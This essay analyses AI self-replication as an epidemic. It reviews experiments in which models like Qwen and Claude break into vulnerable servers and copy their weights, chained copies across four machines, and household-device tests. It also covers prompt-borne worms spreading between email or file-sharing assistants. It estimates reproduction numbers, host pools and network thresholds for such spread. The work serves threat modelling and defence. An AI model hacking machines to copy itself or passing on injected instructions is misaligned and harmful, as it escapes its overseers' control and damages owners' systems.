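| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 of 25 | 0% |
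| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

Models improved a lot within each family, and the study dates from May 2026, so newer models probably do better still. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed a model more than four times its size, which matters because smaller models fit on more machines. Comparisons between the Qwen and commercial models are less reliable, because the Qwen agents used different harnesses and handed the copying to a second agent.

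Nearly all the improvement across the Claude models was in the steps after the break-in. All three versions gained full control of the target in at least 97% of the runs they didn't refuse. Opus 4 then copied the model's weights in only 22% of runs. Opus 4.5 copied them in 86%, but usually failed to get the copy to respond. Opus 4.6 completed both steps most of the time.

In Guan and colleagues' study, by contrast, agents failed more often at breaking in than at copying themselves. Each study made one of these steps easier than it would be for an agent that had to break into varied machines without ready-made copying tools. Multiplying the success rates for the harder step in each study gives a rough estimate for such an agent. Guan's agents gained control in 34% of attempts. In Palisade's tests, the two most successful Qwen models produced a working replica 30% and 57% of the time after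 gaining control. The estimate is therefore between 10% and 19% per attempt, compared with about 31% for Guan's worm and up to 81% for Opus 4.6.

### Success over three generations

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. After Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had replicated, they saved the state of the machine it had taken over and launched an attack on a second target from that state. They then did the same for a third target, calling each step a hop.

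| Hop | Working replicas, excluding refusals | Share of all runs | Targets needed for one copy on average, excluding refusals | Targets needed, counting refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% | 5.2 | 14 |
| Second | 10 of 114 (9%) | 9% | 11 | 11 |
| Third | 6 of 94 (6%) | 1% | 16 | 70 |

The decline from 19% to 6% may not reflect poor copying fidelity, because each hop had a different target and the test became stricter. In the later hops, a replica had to launch the next agent as well as answer queries. The samples are also small. The 19% comes from 9 successes in 47 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 33%.

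Agents gained full control in 64% of runs at the first hop, 94% at the second and 96% at the third, so the replicas hadn't become worse at breaking in. But once in control, agents produced a working replica 30% of the time at the first hop and only 9% and 7% at the next two. That difference is too large to be mainly chance. One possible cause is that the researchers had set up the first machine, while agents had set up the later ones, each in its own way. If so, fidelity would drop once, when agents start working from machines that other agents have set up, and then stay near 1. The similar results at the second and third hops fit this explanation, but the stricter test could have caused the same drop.

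The experimenters also restarted the agent at every hop, and only from machines where the previous copy had worked. In a variant where each replica had to start the next agent itself, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 1 of 16, or 6% each. Air and colleagues describe these rates as close to the first-hop rates. The larger model's rate is a third of its first-hop rate, but with so few successes the difference could be chance.

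### How many targets a copy needs

On average, a copy replaces itself if the number of suitable targets it attempts, multiplied by its success rate, is at least 1. At a 19% success rate, it needs more than five targets. At 6%, it needs about 17, or 16 using the unrounded success rate from the third hop. Counting refusals, it needs 70 targets at the third hop.

These numbers only bring R up to 1. If the success rate falls and then levels off, the later rate determines whether spread continues. Suppose the Palisade rates apply, with 6% for every generation after the third. If each copy attempts 10 targets, the average number of copies is 1.9 in the first generation, 1.7 in the second and 1.1 in the third, and it keeps falling. With 20 targets each, the averages are 3.8, 6.7 and 8.6, and they keep rising.

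Switching models has an even stronger effect. Opus 4.6 would produce about eight replicas from ten targets, but those replicas would run Qwen. At the success rates for later hops, each would make only 0.6 to 0.9 further copies from ten new targets, so the chain of copies would probably die out despite the initial 81% success rate.

The calculation allows one attempt per target. If failures are due to chance, an agent that makes up to five attempts on a target, each with a 19% chance of success, would succeed 65% of the time. Two targets would then be enough for R to be above 1. But Guan's results show that almost every attempt fails on some machines, so retries help less than this suggests. The number of targets a copy needs is probably between the numbers the two calculations give, and each retry takes time during which an owner might notice.

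### The chain across four machines

The best-known result of the Palisade study is a chain of copies across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first machine. The model broke into the second machine, copied itself there and started the copy, which did the same to the third, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the last replica was still working.

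The chain shows that copies can work without experimenters restarting them, but it doesn't give a success rate. If this model succeeded 33% of the time, as it did on the first target, it would succeed three times in a row about once in 27 tries. The model may have been lucky, or more reliable on these machines than in the earlier tests.

The chain also could not have shown growth, because the researchers had arranged for each copy to find exactly one target. Each copy could therefore make at most one other, so R could not exceed 1 in this design, even for a perfect agent.

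### Objections and replies

Several outside experts have questioned how far these experiments apply to real networks. In Live Science, Jeff Watkins describes Palisade's result as "a sequence of fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks", and Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School calls it "more a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling." Both descriptions are fair, but neither is a reason to expect little spread. Code Red spread widely using conventional methods and a flaw for which Microsoft had already released a patch.

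A more serious objection is that the researchers told the models to replicate, gave them the tools and pointed them at deliberately vulnerable machines. Air and colleagues largely accept this. They say that real systems would have defences their targets lacked, and that real web applications rarely expose login details as theirs did. They reply that their main contribution is the copying after the break-in, and that AI hacking ability is advancing separately. They add that they didn't train any model for the task or tune their prompts to a particular open-weight model, so a determined attacker might do better. This is a reasonable defence of the copying results, but the break-in rates are best read as upper limits for those models on ordinary servers.

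Guan and colleagues are also open about using what they call a worst-case network, where every machine was vulnerable, none had security software, and each could contact all the others. Making every machine vulnerable directly raises the success rate. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness, and agents spent a full attempt on each, the rate would fall from about 31% to about 3%, and each new copy would take more than 30 attempts on average. The drop would be smaller if agents learned to skip well-protected machines quickly.

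The experts in Live Science also say AI worms would be conspicuous, because moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that organisations running AI systems move large models all the time. That reply is convincing for the GPU servers their agents need, but less so for other machines. Large transfers are also less of an issue for a worm like Guan's, because most of its copies could use a model running elsewhere.

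In The New York Times' *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), an expert named Lahav makes a more general form of this objection: "They do weird stuff, and that can trigger security defences." Lahav also warned that AI would continue to improve. Guan and colleagues agree that their worm leaves consistent traces that defenders could look for, but say that they deliberately gave it no way to hide and that a future attacker might add one.

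Neither study ran its agents against active defences, so the size of this effect is unknown, but a simple calculation shows how much it could matter. If each attempt has a chance s of producing a copy and a chance d of getting the attacking copy detected and removed, a copy makes 1/d attempts on average. With plenty of targets, its R is then s/d. At Guan's rate of about 31%, defenders would have to remove the attacking copy on nearly one attempt in three to bring R below 1. At Palisade's third-hop rate, removing it on one in 16 would be enough.

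## How many machines could host a copy

The calculation above assumes that a copy never runs short of targets. How soon it would do so depends on the host pool, meaning all the machines that could carry a copy. For one kind of machine, such as office PCs or TV boxes, the size of the pool is

N = M × r × v × c

M is the number of machines in existence, r is the share of them a copy can reach, v is the share of reachable machines it can break into, and c is the share of those that can run the model or use inference from a machine that can. The total is the sum of N over every kind of machine. For an ordinary worm, c is close to 1 because nearly every machine the worm can break into can also run it.

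Each share must be measured among the machines that met the previous condition, so multiplying figures from separate surveys can give the wrong answer. Suppose a copy can reach 1 million computers, of which 10% are vulnerable and 10% have a suitable GPU. Multiplying these shares gives a pool of 10,000. But owners probably look after expensive machines better than cheap ones. If only 1% of the computers with a suitable GPU are vulnerable, the pool is 1,000.

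### Three worms and their pools

Witty, a worm released in March 2004, could infect only computers running certain products from one security company, Internet Security Systems. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, put the number of infected hosts at about 12,000. They counted with a network telescope, a block of mostly unused addresses that covered about one in 256 on the Internet. A worm that probes at random hits these addresses often. Nobody has a reason to contact them, so a machine that does is probably infected. Witty infected most of the vulnerable computers within 45 minutes.

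A pool this small would have held back a slower worm. Only about one address in 358,000 was vulnerable, so a host probing 11 times a second, as Code Red's hosts did, would have found a new victim about every nine hours. Witty's hosts together sent more than 11 million probes a second at the peak, or about 900 each. At that rate, each host would have found about nine new victims an hour at the start. The size of the pool limited the outbreak to 12,000 machines but didn't keep the worm below the threshold.

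Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, exploited a flaw in Windows itself, so it could potentially infect much of the world's stock of PCs. Infected machines regularly tried to contact a changing list of web domains for instructions. The Conficker Working Group, a coalition of companies and researchers, took control of many of these domains and logged the IP addresses that contacted them. It recorded about 7 million addresses in late 2009 and estimated that the number of infected machines was 25% to 75% of that, or about 1.8 to 5.3 million. Microsoft had released a patch before the worm appeared, but many owners hadn't installed it and were slow to remove the worm.

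Mirai infected household and office devices such as cameras, routers and video recorders in 2016, mostly by trying factory-set passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) counts how many infected addresses were probing at the same time, based on traffic sent to 4.7 million unused IP addresses. The count stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 for much of the autumn and peaked at about 600,000 in late November, after a new variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers.

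The total number of machines was a poor guide to how many Mirai could infect. Gartner, a research company, forecast that 6.4 billion connected devices would be in use in 2016, and Mirai at its peak had infected about one in 10,000 of them. The jump in November came from a change in the worm, since the number of home routers had hardly changed. An AI agent that works out a separate approach for each target could raise v in the same way without a person writing a new variant. Guan and colleagues make this argument about patching, which closes one path into a machine while the agent looks for others. But their experiment can't show how large v would be on ordinary networks, because they gave every machine a weakness.

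### Why addresses aren't machines

All three population figures started as counts of Internet addresses. Many providers occasionally give a customer a new address, so one infected machine can appear in the records several times. In Witty's case, the number of addresses kept rising after the worm had run out of new machines to infect.

Counting IP addresses overstates the number of infected machines, and the error grows the longer the count runs. For ten days in 2009, Stone-Gross and colleagues took over the control system of Torpig, a botnet (a network of infected machines under one operator's command). They saw more than 1.2 million addresses, but identifiers sent by the infected machines showed that there were only about 180,000 of them. Counting addresses would have overestimated the botnet's size almost sevenfold. Code Red II gave a similar result in 2001, with about 2 million addresses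 over two weeks but at most 143,000 in any ten-minute period.

Counting addresses can also underestimate the number of machines, because all the computers in an office or home often share one address. A count over a few minutes or hours avoids most of the duplicates, but it misses machines that are switched off and still counts machines that share an address as one. For an AI agent, the kind of machine also matters, and there might be one TV box or a rack of GPU servers behind a shared address.

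### Hardware that can run a model

The Witty worm fitted in a single packet of data and could run on any computer with the vulnerable software, but an AI model needs enough memory to hold its weights. The memory needed in gigabytes is roughly the number of parameters in billions times the number of bits per parameter, divided by eight. Quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits, saves memory but loses some quality. At 4 bits, a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 4.5 gigabytes and a 26-billion-parameter model about 13, plus working space.

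The largest commercial models are far beyond this range. Some may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). Even at 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take 2.5 terabytes and fill more than thirty data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Jeff Watkins gives the same reason in Live Science for dismissing the idea that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could currently replicate itself.

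The range of machines that can run small models has widened quickly. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 432*, discussed prototype malware that used a language model already installed on the victim's computer. It worked with some help, but most computers had neither a model nor a chip powerful enough to run one. The malware's developer thought the technique was limited to high-end workstations and new PCs with dedicated AI hardware.

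Hobbyists have since run larger models on much older machines. *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon* (Findley, 2026) describes a storage server, worth under $300 and with no GPU, that runs a 26-billion-parameter Google model at five tokens (words or parts of words) a second, which is about reading speed. *Jailbroken PS4 runs 9-billion-parameter AI model* (Downing, 2026) reports that a PlayStation 4, a games console released in 2013, runs Qwen3.5-9B several times faster than that without an Internet connection.

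| Hardware | Model | Output speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Home-automation board with 4 GB of memory | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 13 |
| PlayStation 4 | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 31–39 |
| 13-year-old server, no GPU | Gemma 4, 26 billion | 5.2 |
| 15 Android TV boxes working together | Gemma 4, 26 billion | 0.39 |

In the console and server examples, a person had prepared the machine to run the model. The console's owner had removed its software restrictions, and Findley needed Claude's help to get the model running after a weaker model had failed. These cases show that the hardware is sufficient, but not that a small model arriving on such a machine could set itself up there.

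A model small enough to fit on a machine may also be too weak to copy itself. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports tests on the home-automation board. A 1-billion-parameter model followed simple rules and converted "about a third" into 33%. But when asked to switch on a garage light, which wasn't on its list of three permitted devices, it issued the command anyway. A 4-billion-parameter version needed about 3.6 gigabytes of memory, and the board had only 3 free. Six prompts on one evening are weak evidence about small models in general, but the memory limit applies to any device of this kind that is already doing another job. For such devices, c depends on the size of the smallest model that can carry out the whole copying process, which is unknown.

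### Anthropic's household-device experiments

Zhou and Freeman studied this problem with several models, and Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) lists Qwen3.5-9B, Llama3.1-8B, Gemma4-26B-A4B, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 among them. The models had different roles in different experiments, so a result for one may not apply to the others.

A 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware by working out how to use unfamiliar devices, whereas the author of an ordinary worm has to prepare for each type in advance. An agent that can adapt may therefore have a higher c across a mixed collection of devices. However, 8 of 9 is a share of hardware types rather than of machines, and some types are much more common than others. If the ninth type were the most common one in people's homes, the agent would miss a large part of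 the pool.

In a separate demonstration, Zhou and Freeman connected 15 off-brand Android TV boxes and split a 26-billion-parameter model among them. Nolan reports that each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model alone. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 300-token answer would take nearly 13 minutes. Agents in Guan's experiment needed hundreds of queries for each target. Three hundred such answers would take the TV boxes about two and two-thirds days, not counting the time to read each prompt. This is broadly in line with Anthropic's expectation that such a replicator would double over days.

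The demonstration also complicates the count of hosts, because one working copy may need many machines. If it needs 15 TV boxes, a pool of 1.5 million boxes can hold at most 100,000 copies. The boxes in each group would also need good connections to one another, and few homes contain 15 of them. A group spread across different homes would have to pass intermediate results over the Internet and would probably run even more slowly.

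Zhou and Freeman tested copying on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, rather than on real TV boxes. They cut the machines off from the outside with a firewall and started a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2 was the only openly downloadable model that completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in 4 of 5 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%.

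The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two simplifications that matter for the host pool. First, every device had an open port that required no login, which sets both r and v to 1, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. Second, the model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it, and the worm installed different models on the devices.

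Nolan reports that smaller models got better at setting up a model when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later generations, so copying fidelity for this step was above 1. If this held outside the laboratory, c would rise during an outbreak as copies learned about more kinds of device.

Zhou and Freeman project, as a rough estimate, that small models will match GLM-5.2 on the simplified test by the end of 2026. Even if they are right, the models that can do the work may still be too big for a single cheap device. A model with 30 billion parameters, the upper end of the group that can already do many of the steps, takes about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, nearly four times the memory of one of the TV boxes.

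Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the targets had no login protection. In his view, the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still didn't demonstrate self-replication. He is right about the set-up, and Zhou and Freeman themselves wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." No model in the study broke into a protected household device, ran there, and directed the next copy from it. The study therefore can't be used to estimate v, but its evidence that cheap hardware can run useful models still helps estimate c.

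### Recent counts and what they measure

Each published count covers only some factors of the product, and none covers all four for AI agents.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined power of more than 15 million H100s, a common data-centre GPU. Servers often hold eight such chips, so M might be roughly 2 million machines. Almost all of these machines could run a model, so c is close to 1, but most are inside the private networks of large companies. The share that an outsider could reach and break into is probably very small, and no good public measurement of it exists.

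SentinelLABS and Censys, two security research groups, searched the open Internet for computers running Ollama, a popular program for using models on one's own hardware. In January 2026 they reported finding about 175,000 over 293 days. Only 13% of them, about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times. The larger figure probably includes many machines that were online only briefly, and some counted twice under different addresses. These counts combine M, r and c for machines that already run a model. They don't measure v, since a server that accepts prompts from strangers doesn't necessarily let them install anything. But a copy that only uses these servers for inference may not need to install anything on them.

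Counts of household botnets combine M, r and v. The security company Synthient estimated in January 2026 that the Kimwolf botnet had infected more than 2 million devices, many of them Android TV boxes. In a July 2025 lawsuit, Google put another botnet, BADBOX 2.0, at more than 10 million devices. BADBOX 2.0 is a weaker guide to what a worm could reach, because many of its devices already carried the malware when their owners bought them. Both botnets are much larger than Mirai was at its peak, which suggests that the supply of poorly protected household devices hasn't shrunk. Neither count measures how much free memory the devices had.

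### Reasons to expect a small pool or a large one

The pool of machines that could host a copy is probably small, mainly because capable models need a lot of memory. Machines with enough of it are relatively expensive, so their owners have more reason to protect them. A model also competes for memory with the host's other programs. On Saxton's board, the 4-billion-parameter version would have left less than a gigabyte for the program that ran the house. If the lights stopped working as a result, the owner would probably investigate.

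Limited bandwidth also makes copying harder. A 9-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits takes about half an hour to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, and the 119-gigabyte model in the Palisade experiments would take about 13 hours. Bandwidth is a weaker reason than memory to expect a small pool, because a slow transfer delays a copy but excludes a machine only if the transfer fails or someone notices it. Copies that download the weights from a public site avoid the slow upload.

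The pool of possible hosts may be large because the memory requirement keeps falling. In the Palisade tests, a model with 27 billion parameters outperformed one with 122 billion. The games console and the old server show how much existing hardware could become suitable. Guan and colleagues think that past evaluations underrated small models because such models hold less technical knowledge, and that a good harness can supply much of what they lack. Their results support this, at least when people have designed the harness beforehand.

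Shared inference increases the number of possible hosts even more, because each infected GPU server in a design like Guan's allows many weaker machines to host a copy. But those copies have to share the server's capacity. Ten thousand infected cameras that depend on one GPU can make no more attempts in total than that GPU can plan, so the number of hosts would greatly overstate how fast the worm could spread. If the GPU's owners disconnect it, the copies on cameras with no other source of inference also stop.

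### An illustrative estimate for household devices

The two botnets give a rough range for M × r × v, the number of household devices that an attacker could reach and break into. The values for c are assumptions. In the low case, copies can't borrow inference, and only one such device in a thousand has enough spare memory for a sufficiently capable model. In the high case, every device can borrow inference.

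| Factor | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that an agent could reach and break into (M × r × v) | 2 million | 10 million |
| Share able to run a model or borrow inference (c) | 0.1% | 100% |
| Host pool (N) | 2,000 | 10 million |

The high case is 5,000 times the low one. The number of vulnerable devices accounts for a factor of 5, and the ability to run or borrow a model accounts for a factor of 1,000. Better counts of insecure TV boxes would therefore narrow the range very little. Finding the smallest model that can complete every step of copying would help much more, as would measuring how many copies one inference server can support.

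Nearly all data-centre GPU servers can run a model, so the uncertainty about how many could host a copy comes from not knowing what share an agent could reach and break into. With 2 million servers, a share of one in 1,000 gives 2,000 possible hosts, and a share of one in 100,000 gives 20.

The 10 million in the high case is also an upper limit on hosts, and the number of copies working at any moment could be far lower. Suppose all the borrowed inference came from the 23,000 regularly visible Ollama servers, and each could handle ten queries at once, which is a generous assumption for machines some of which are home PCs. About 230,000 copies, or 2% of the 10 million, could then run inference at the same time, while the rest waited for a response. To make more attempts, the worm would have to take over more machines that can run a model, whereas an agent that rents servers could pay for more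 capacity.

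## Which hosts can reach which

A copy can use only the hosts it can contact. A copy on an office computer might reach every machine in that office but none in the office next door. A worm may therefore spread in one network and die out in another, even if both have the same number of hosts, success rate per attempt and removal rate.

### Why random mixing misleads

Random mixing is a reasonable assumption for Code Red, which chose addresses at random. It is much less reasonable for a program that spreads through address books, stored passwords or shared files, because some computers have many such connections and most have few.

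Kephart and White's 1991 threshold depends on the average number of connections per host. Let β be the rate at which an infected host infects one particular neighbour, meaning a host it can contact directly, and let γ be the removal rate as before. If every host has about k neighbours, a worm dies out when β/γ is below 1/k.

Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (2008), give a rule for networks of any shape. It starts from a table with a row and a column for every host, which has a 1 wherever two hosts can contact each other and a 0 everywhere else. The largest eigenvalue of this table, λ, is a number that measures how quickly routes through the network multiply. Once routes are long, each extra step multiplies the number of possible routes by about λ on average. The worm dies out when

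β/γ < 1/λ

The number of infections grows in proportion to βλ with each step away from the first host, while owners remove infected hosts at rate γ, so βλ/γ acts as a reproduction number. If every host has exactly k neighbours, λ equals k and the rule is the same as Kephart and White's. If some hosts have many more neighbours than others, λ is higher than the average number of neighbours, and a weaker worm can keep spreading.

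Chakrabarti and colleagues calculated λ for six networks. The averages below follow from their counts of hosts and links.

| Network | Hosts | Average neighbours | λ | λ divided by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated random network | 256 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 1.1 |
| Email inside a research institution | 1,049 | 71 | 83 | 1.2 |
| Simulated network with some large hubs | 3,000 | 4.0 | 12 | 2.9 |
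| Email at the company Enron | 33,696 | 21 | 118 | 5.5 |
| Links between the separately run networks that make up the Internet | 11,461 | 5.7 | 75 | 13 |
| One hub with 10,000 neighbours | 10,001 | 2.0 | 100 | 50 |

The last column shows how many times too high the threshold would be if it came from the average alone. (In the email networks each "host" is an address, and in the Internet network it is a whole provider or organisation.)

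The single hub shows why the threshold can't be calculated from the average number of neighbours. Its threshold is a β/γ of 0.01, whereas the average of two neighbours per host would put it at 0.5. At 0.01, an infected hub infects about 100 of its 10,000 neighbours before its owner cleans it, and each of those has about a 1% chance of infecting the hub again. The hub is therefore reinfected once on average, which is just enough to keep the worm going.

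That loop needs a hub that is still vulnerable after cleaning. If the owner also patched it, the outbreak would end with those 100 neighbours. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2010) shows that worms below the 1/λ threshold still die out when removal is permanent. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* (Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, 2008) also shows that small outbreaks below the threshold stay small, but its proof that worms above it infect many hosts covers only some kinds of network. So when owners patch, a value below the threshold is good evidence of safety, though a value above it doesn't always mean a large outbreak.

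Chakrabarti and colleagues also tested the rule in simulations that began with every host infected and ran for 10,000 steps. The infection died out below the threshold and persisted above it. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) points out that chance would eventually end any outbreak in a finite network, even far above the threshold, but Chakrabarti and colleagues note that this could take as long as the age of the universe.

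### Splitting a network into groups

In the network that Guan and colleagues used, all 33 machines could contact one another. Each had 32 neighbours, so λ was 32. If the owner split such a network into three isolated groups of 11, each machine would have 10 neighbours and λ would be 10. The threshold above which a worm can sustain itself would rise from a β/γ of about 0.03 to 0.1. At a β/γ of 0.05, the reproduction number would be 1.6 in the single network and 0.5 in the divided one. A worm with a β/γ above 0.1 could still spread within the group of 11 machines where it started, but it couldn't infect machines outside that group.

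Real divisions are often incomplete because some machines have to communicate across them. A few links between groups can make an outbreak much larger while hardly changing the threshold. If one link joined each pair of groups, λ would rise only to about 10.2. A worm well below the threshold would still die out, but one above it could now reach all 33 machines.

Chakrabarti and colleagues give a similar example, in which a single host connects two tightly linked groups. Protecting this bridge lowers λ by about 0.5%, compared with 0.2% for an ordinary member of either group. They conclude that the bridge is the best host to protect, even though it has fewer neighbours than the others. That seems right, mainly because a worm in one group cannot reach the other when the bridge is protected, and less because of the small change in λ.

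The calculation for 33 hosts also assumes that an infected machine attacks all its neighbours at once, so a third as many neighbours means about a third as many infections. But if an AI agent works on one target at a time and has time for eight attempts before its owner removes it, it can make all eight in a group of 11 as easily as in a network of 33. Splitting the network would then cap the outbreak and make R fall sooner as targets ran out, but R0 would be about the same. Segmentation is therefore probably better at containing outbreaks of slow, selective agents than at preventing them.

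### Networks with very large hubs

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001) proposed that some networks have no threshold. The paper started from records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000, many of which stayed rare but survived for a long time. Viruses that infected documents or the boot sectors of disks typically lasted about 14 months, although antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. In a random-mixing model, a virus below the threshold soon disappears and one well above it becomes common. For so many viruses to persist at low levels, nearly all of them would have to be just above the threshold, which is very unlikely.

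Their explanation was that the viruses spread over a scale-free network, in which most hosts have few neighbours but a small number of hubs have an enormous number. The threshold for β/γ in their model is the average number of neighbours divided by the average of its square:

threshold = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

Squaring gives the hubs a lot of weight. As a scale-free network grows, its largest hubs grow too, and ⟨k²⟩ increases without limit while ⟨k⟩ stays about the same. The threshold therefore falls towards zero, and in an infinitely large network even a very weak virus survives.

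Weak viruses still infect few hosts, however. In an uneven network where hosts have six neighbours on average, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's approximate formula puts the infected share at about 7% when β/γ is 0.1 and about 0.25% when it is 0.05. Both viruses would die out in a network where every host has about six neighbours, because the threshold there is 0.17.

The claim that there is no threshold is not literally true of any real network. Real networks are finite, so each has a largest hub, which limits ⟨k²⟩ and keeps the threshold above zero. But where large hubs exist, the threshold can still be low enough for the claim's practical warning to hold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* calculates that in one scale-free network of about 10,000 hosts, the threshold is close to a tenth of what it would be if every host had the same number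 of neighbours. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) also reports that models with even contacts can overestimate the threshold tenfold or more.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani showed in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks* that a network has an ordinary epidemic threshold, a spreading rate below which an infection dies out, if very well-connected hosts are exponentially rare. Whether they are that rare depends on the connections that a particular worm uses, and few researchers have measured those.

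### A measured email network

In *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002) mapped which users could pass on a virus that sent itself to everyone in a victim's address book. They collected address books from a university computer system and kept the 16,881 users who had read their email in the past 90 days. They found address books for about a quarter of these users. The average user had 3.4 outgoing links to others in the network.

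Very large address books were rarer than in a scale-free network, so the theory of vanishing thresholds doesn't fit this network well. The links were still uneven, and people with large address books tended to appear in many other people's, with a correlation of 0.53. So the users who could pass a virus to the most people were also among the most likely to receive it.

Newman and colleagues then calculated a worst case in which every recipient of a virus passed it to their whole address book. A virus that took hold would reach about 54% of users. Most of the others were safe only because they had no recorded link to anyone in the network. The data left out connections with people outside the university, so their real exposure would have been higher.

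Dezső and Barabási describe email as scale-free in *Halting viruses in scale-free networks*, but they rely on a study of messages sent rather than address books. Newman and colleagues regard records of messages as only indirectly relevant, since most messages don't carry viruses. The Enron network in the table above came from the messages of only 151 employees, who probably look more like hubs than they were because nobody collected the other people's mail.

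### Protecting the best-connected hosts

If hubs make spread easier, protecting them should greatly reduce it. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Immunization of complex networks* compares two simulated networks, each with an average of six neighbours per host and a β/γ of 0.25. In the even network, immunising about 39% of hosts at random stopped the infection. In the scale-free network, random immunisation had to cover nearly every host, but immunising the best-connected 16% was enough.

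Newman and colleagues found something similar in their real network, even though it wasn't scale-free. Protecting the roughly 10% of users with the largest address books reduced the largest possible outbreak to almost nothing. Protecting the same number at random made little difference, and they thought ordinary use of antivirus software was close to random.

Defenders seldom have a complete map of the network, so they can't be sure which hosts are hubs. Dezső and Barabási modelled this by making hubs more likely to receive a cure without guaranteeing that all of them would. Any bias towards hubs restored a threshold above zero, and a stronger bias raised it further. Part of the gain comes from curing hosts faster overall, because in their formula a stronger bias also speeds up cures for hosts with few neighbours. Even so, the total number of cures fell because fewer hosts were infected.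 This is encouraging for defenders who know roughly which servers have the most connections.

### Prompt-borne spread with assumed contacts

Prompt-borne spread also depends on a network of contacts, in this case the messages and files that pass between AI agents. An early example is Morris II, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi published in 2025. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes how it spread between email assistants that automatically stored incoming messages and consulted them when writing new ones. Other groups passed malicious instructions directly from one model to another. These experiments showed that prompts could spread, but calculating a reproduction number also requires a contact rate.

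*AgentWorm*, from March 2026, assumes that each agent has five contacts per cycle of interaction. In its 2,250 trials, the success rate ranged from 40% for the most resistant of five models to 84% for the least resistant. The paper multiplies these rates by the five contacts to get an R0 of 2.0 to 4.2.

Those figures are new infections per cycle, whereas R0 normally counts them over an infected agent's whole lifetime. The paper's other estimate, 21 to 32, covers the whole lifetime, which averages 20 cycles at the assumed reset rate of 5%. Multiplying 2.0 and 4.2 by 20 would give 40 and 84. The published figures are lower because the paper first converts both rates into continuous ones. For the most resistant model, the calculation is

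ln(1 + 2.0) / −ln(1 − 0.05) ≈ 1.10 / 0.051 ≈ 21

Both lifetime calculations also assume that an agent keeps meeting new agents. An agent that met the same five every cycle could infect at most five, however long it lasted. R0 could therefore be below 5 or above 80 with the same measured success rates, depending on who talks to whom. The paper projects that, at the average success rate of 63% and with owners resetting half of infected agents per cycle, the outbreak dies out with one contact per cycle and persists with two or more.

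The success rate isn't quite the right measure of spread either. A trial counted as a success only if the victim stored the instruction, carried out a harmful action and passed the instruction on, but an agent that skips the harmful action can still infect others. Agents passed the instruction on in 55% to 95% of trials, depending on the model. Using those rates would raise the estimate per cycle to between 2.8 and 4.8.

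Other simplifications probably make the estimates too high. *AgentWorm* acknowledges that real channels carry many other messages, that people might notice a suspicious request, and that some owners change the default settings. In the tests, a setting that isolates an agent's tools from the rest of its computer stopped the spread completely, but none of the 82 public configuration files the researchers could read had it switched on.

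### Prompt-borne spread with counted contacts

*Share-Borne AI Virus*, from September 2026, counts transmissions instead. The researchers recorded which assistant read which file in 12 simulated runs of 30 assistants each. They traced each infection to the last file from an infected source that the assistant had read before becoming infected. These counts gave the early reproduction numbers of 1.3 to 2.1.

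Counting contacts lowers the estimate considerably. Over a whole run, an average of 3.6 other assistants read each assistant's files. In the study's smaller tests, an assistant that read an infected file picked up the instruction 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Multiplying these figures, as *AgentWorm* does, gives about 2.5 to 3.6 new infections per assistant, nearly twice the counted number. The product is too high because infected assistants don't put the instruction into every file they write, and some readers have already picked it up from another assistant. In the smaller tests, only 18% to 55% of reads by uninfected assistants involved an infected file, so lack of exposure limited the spread more than resistance did.

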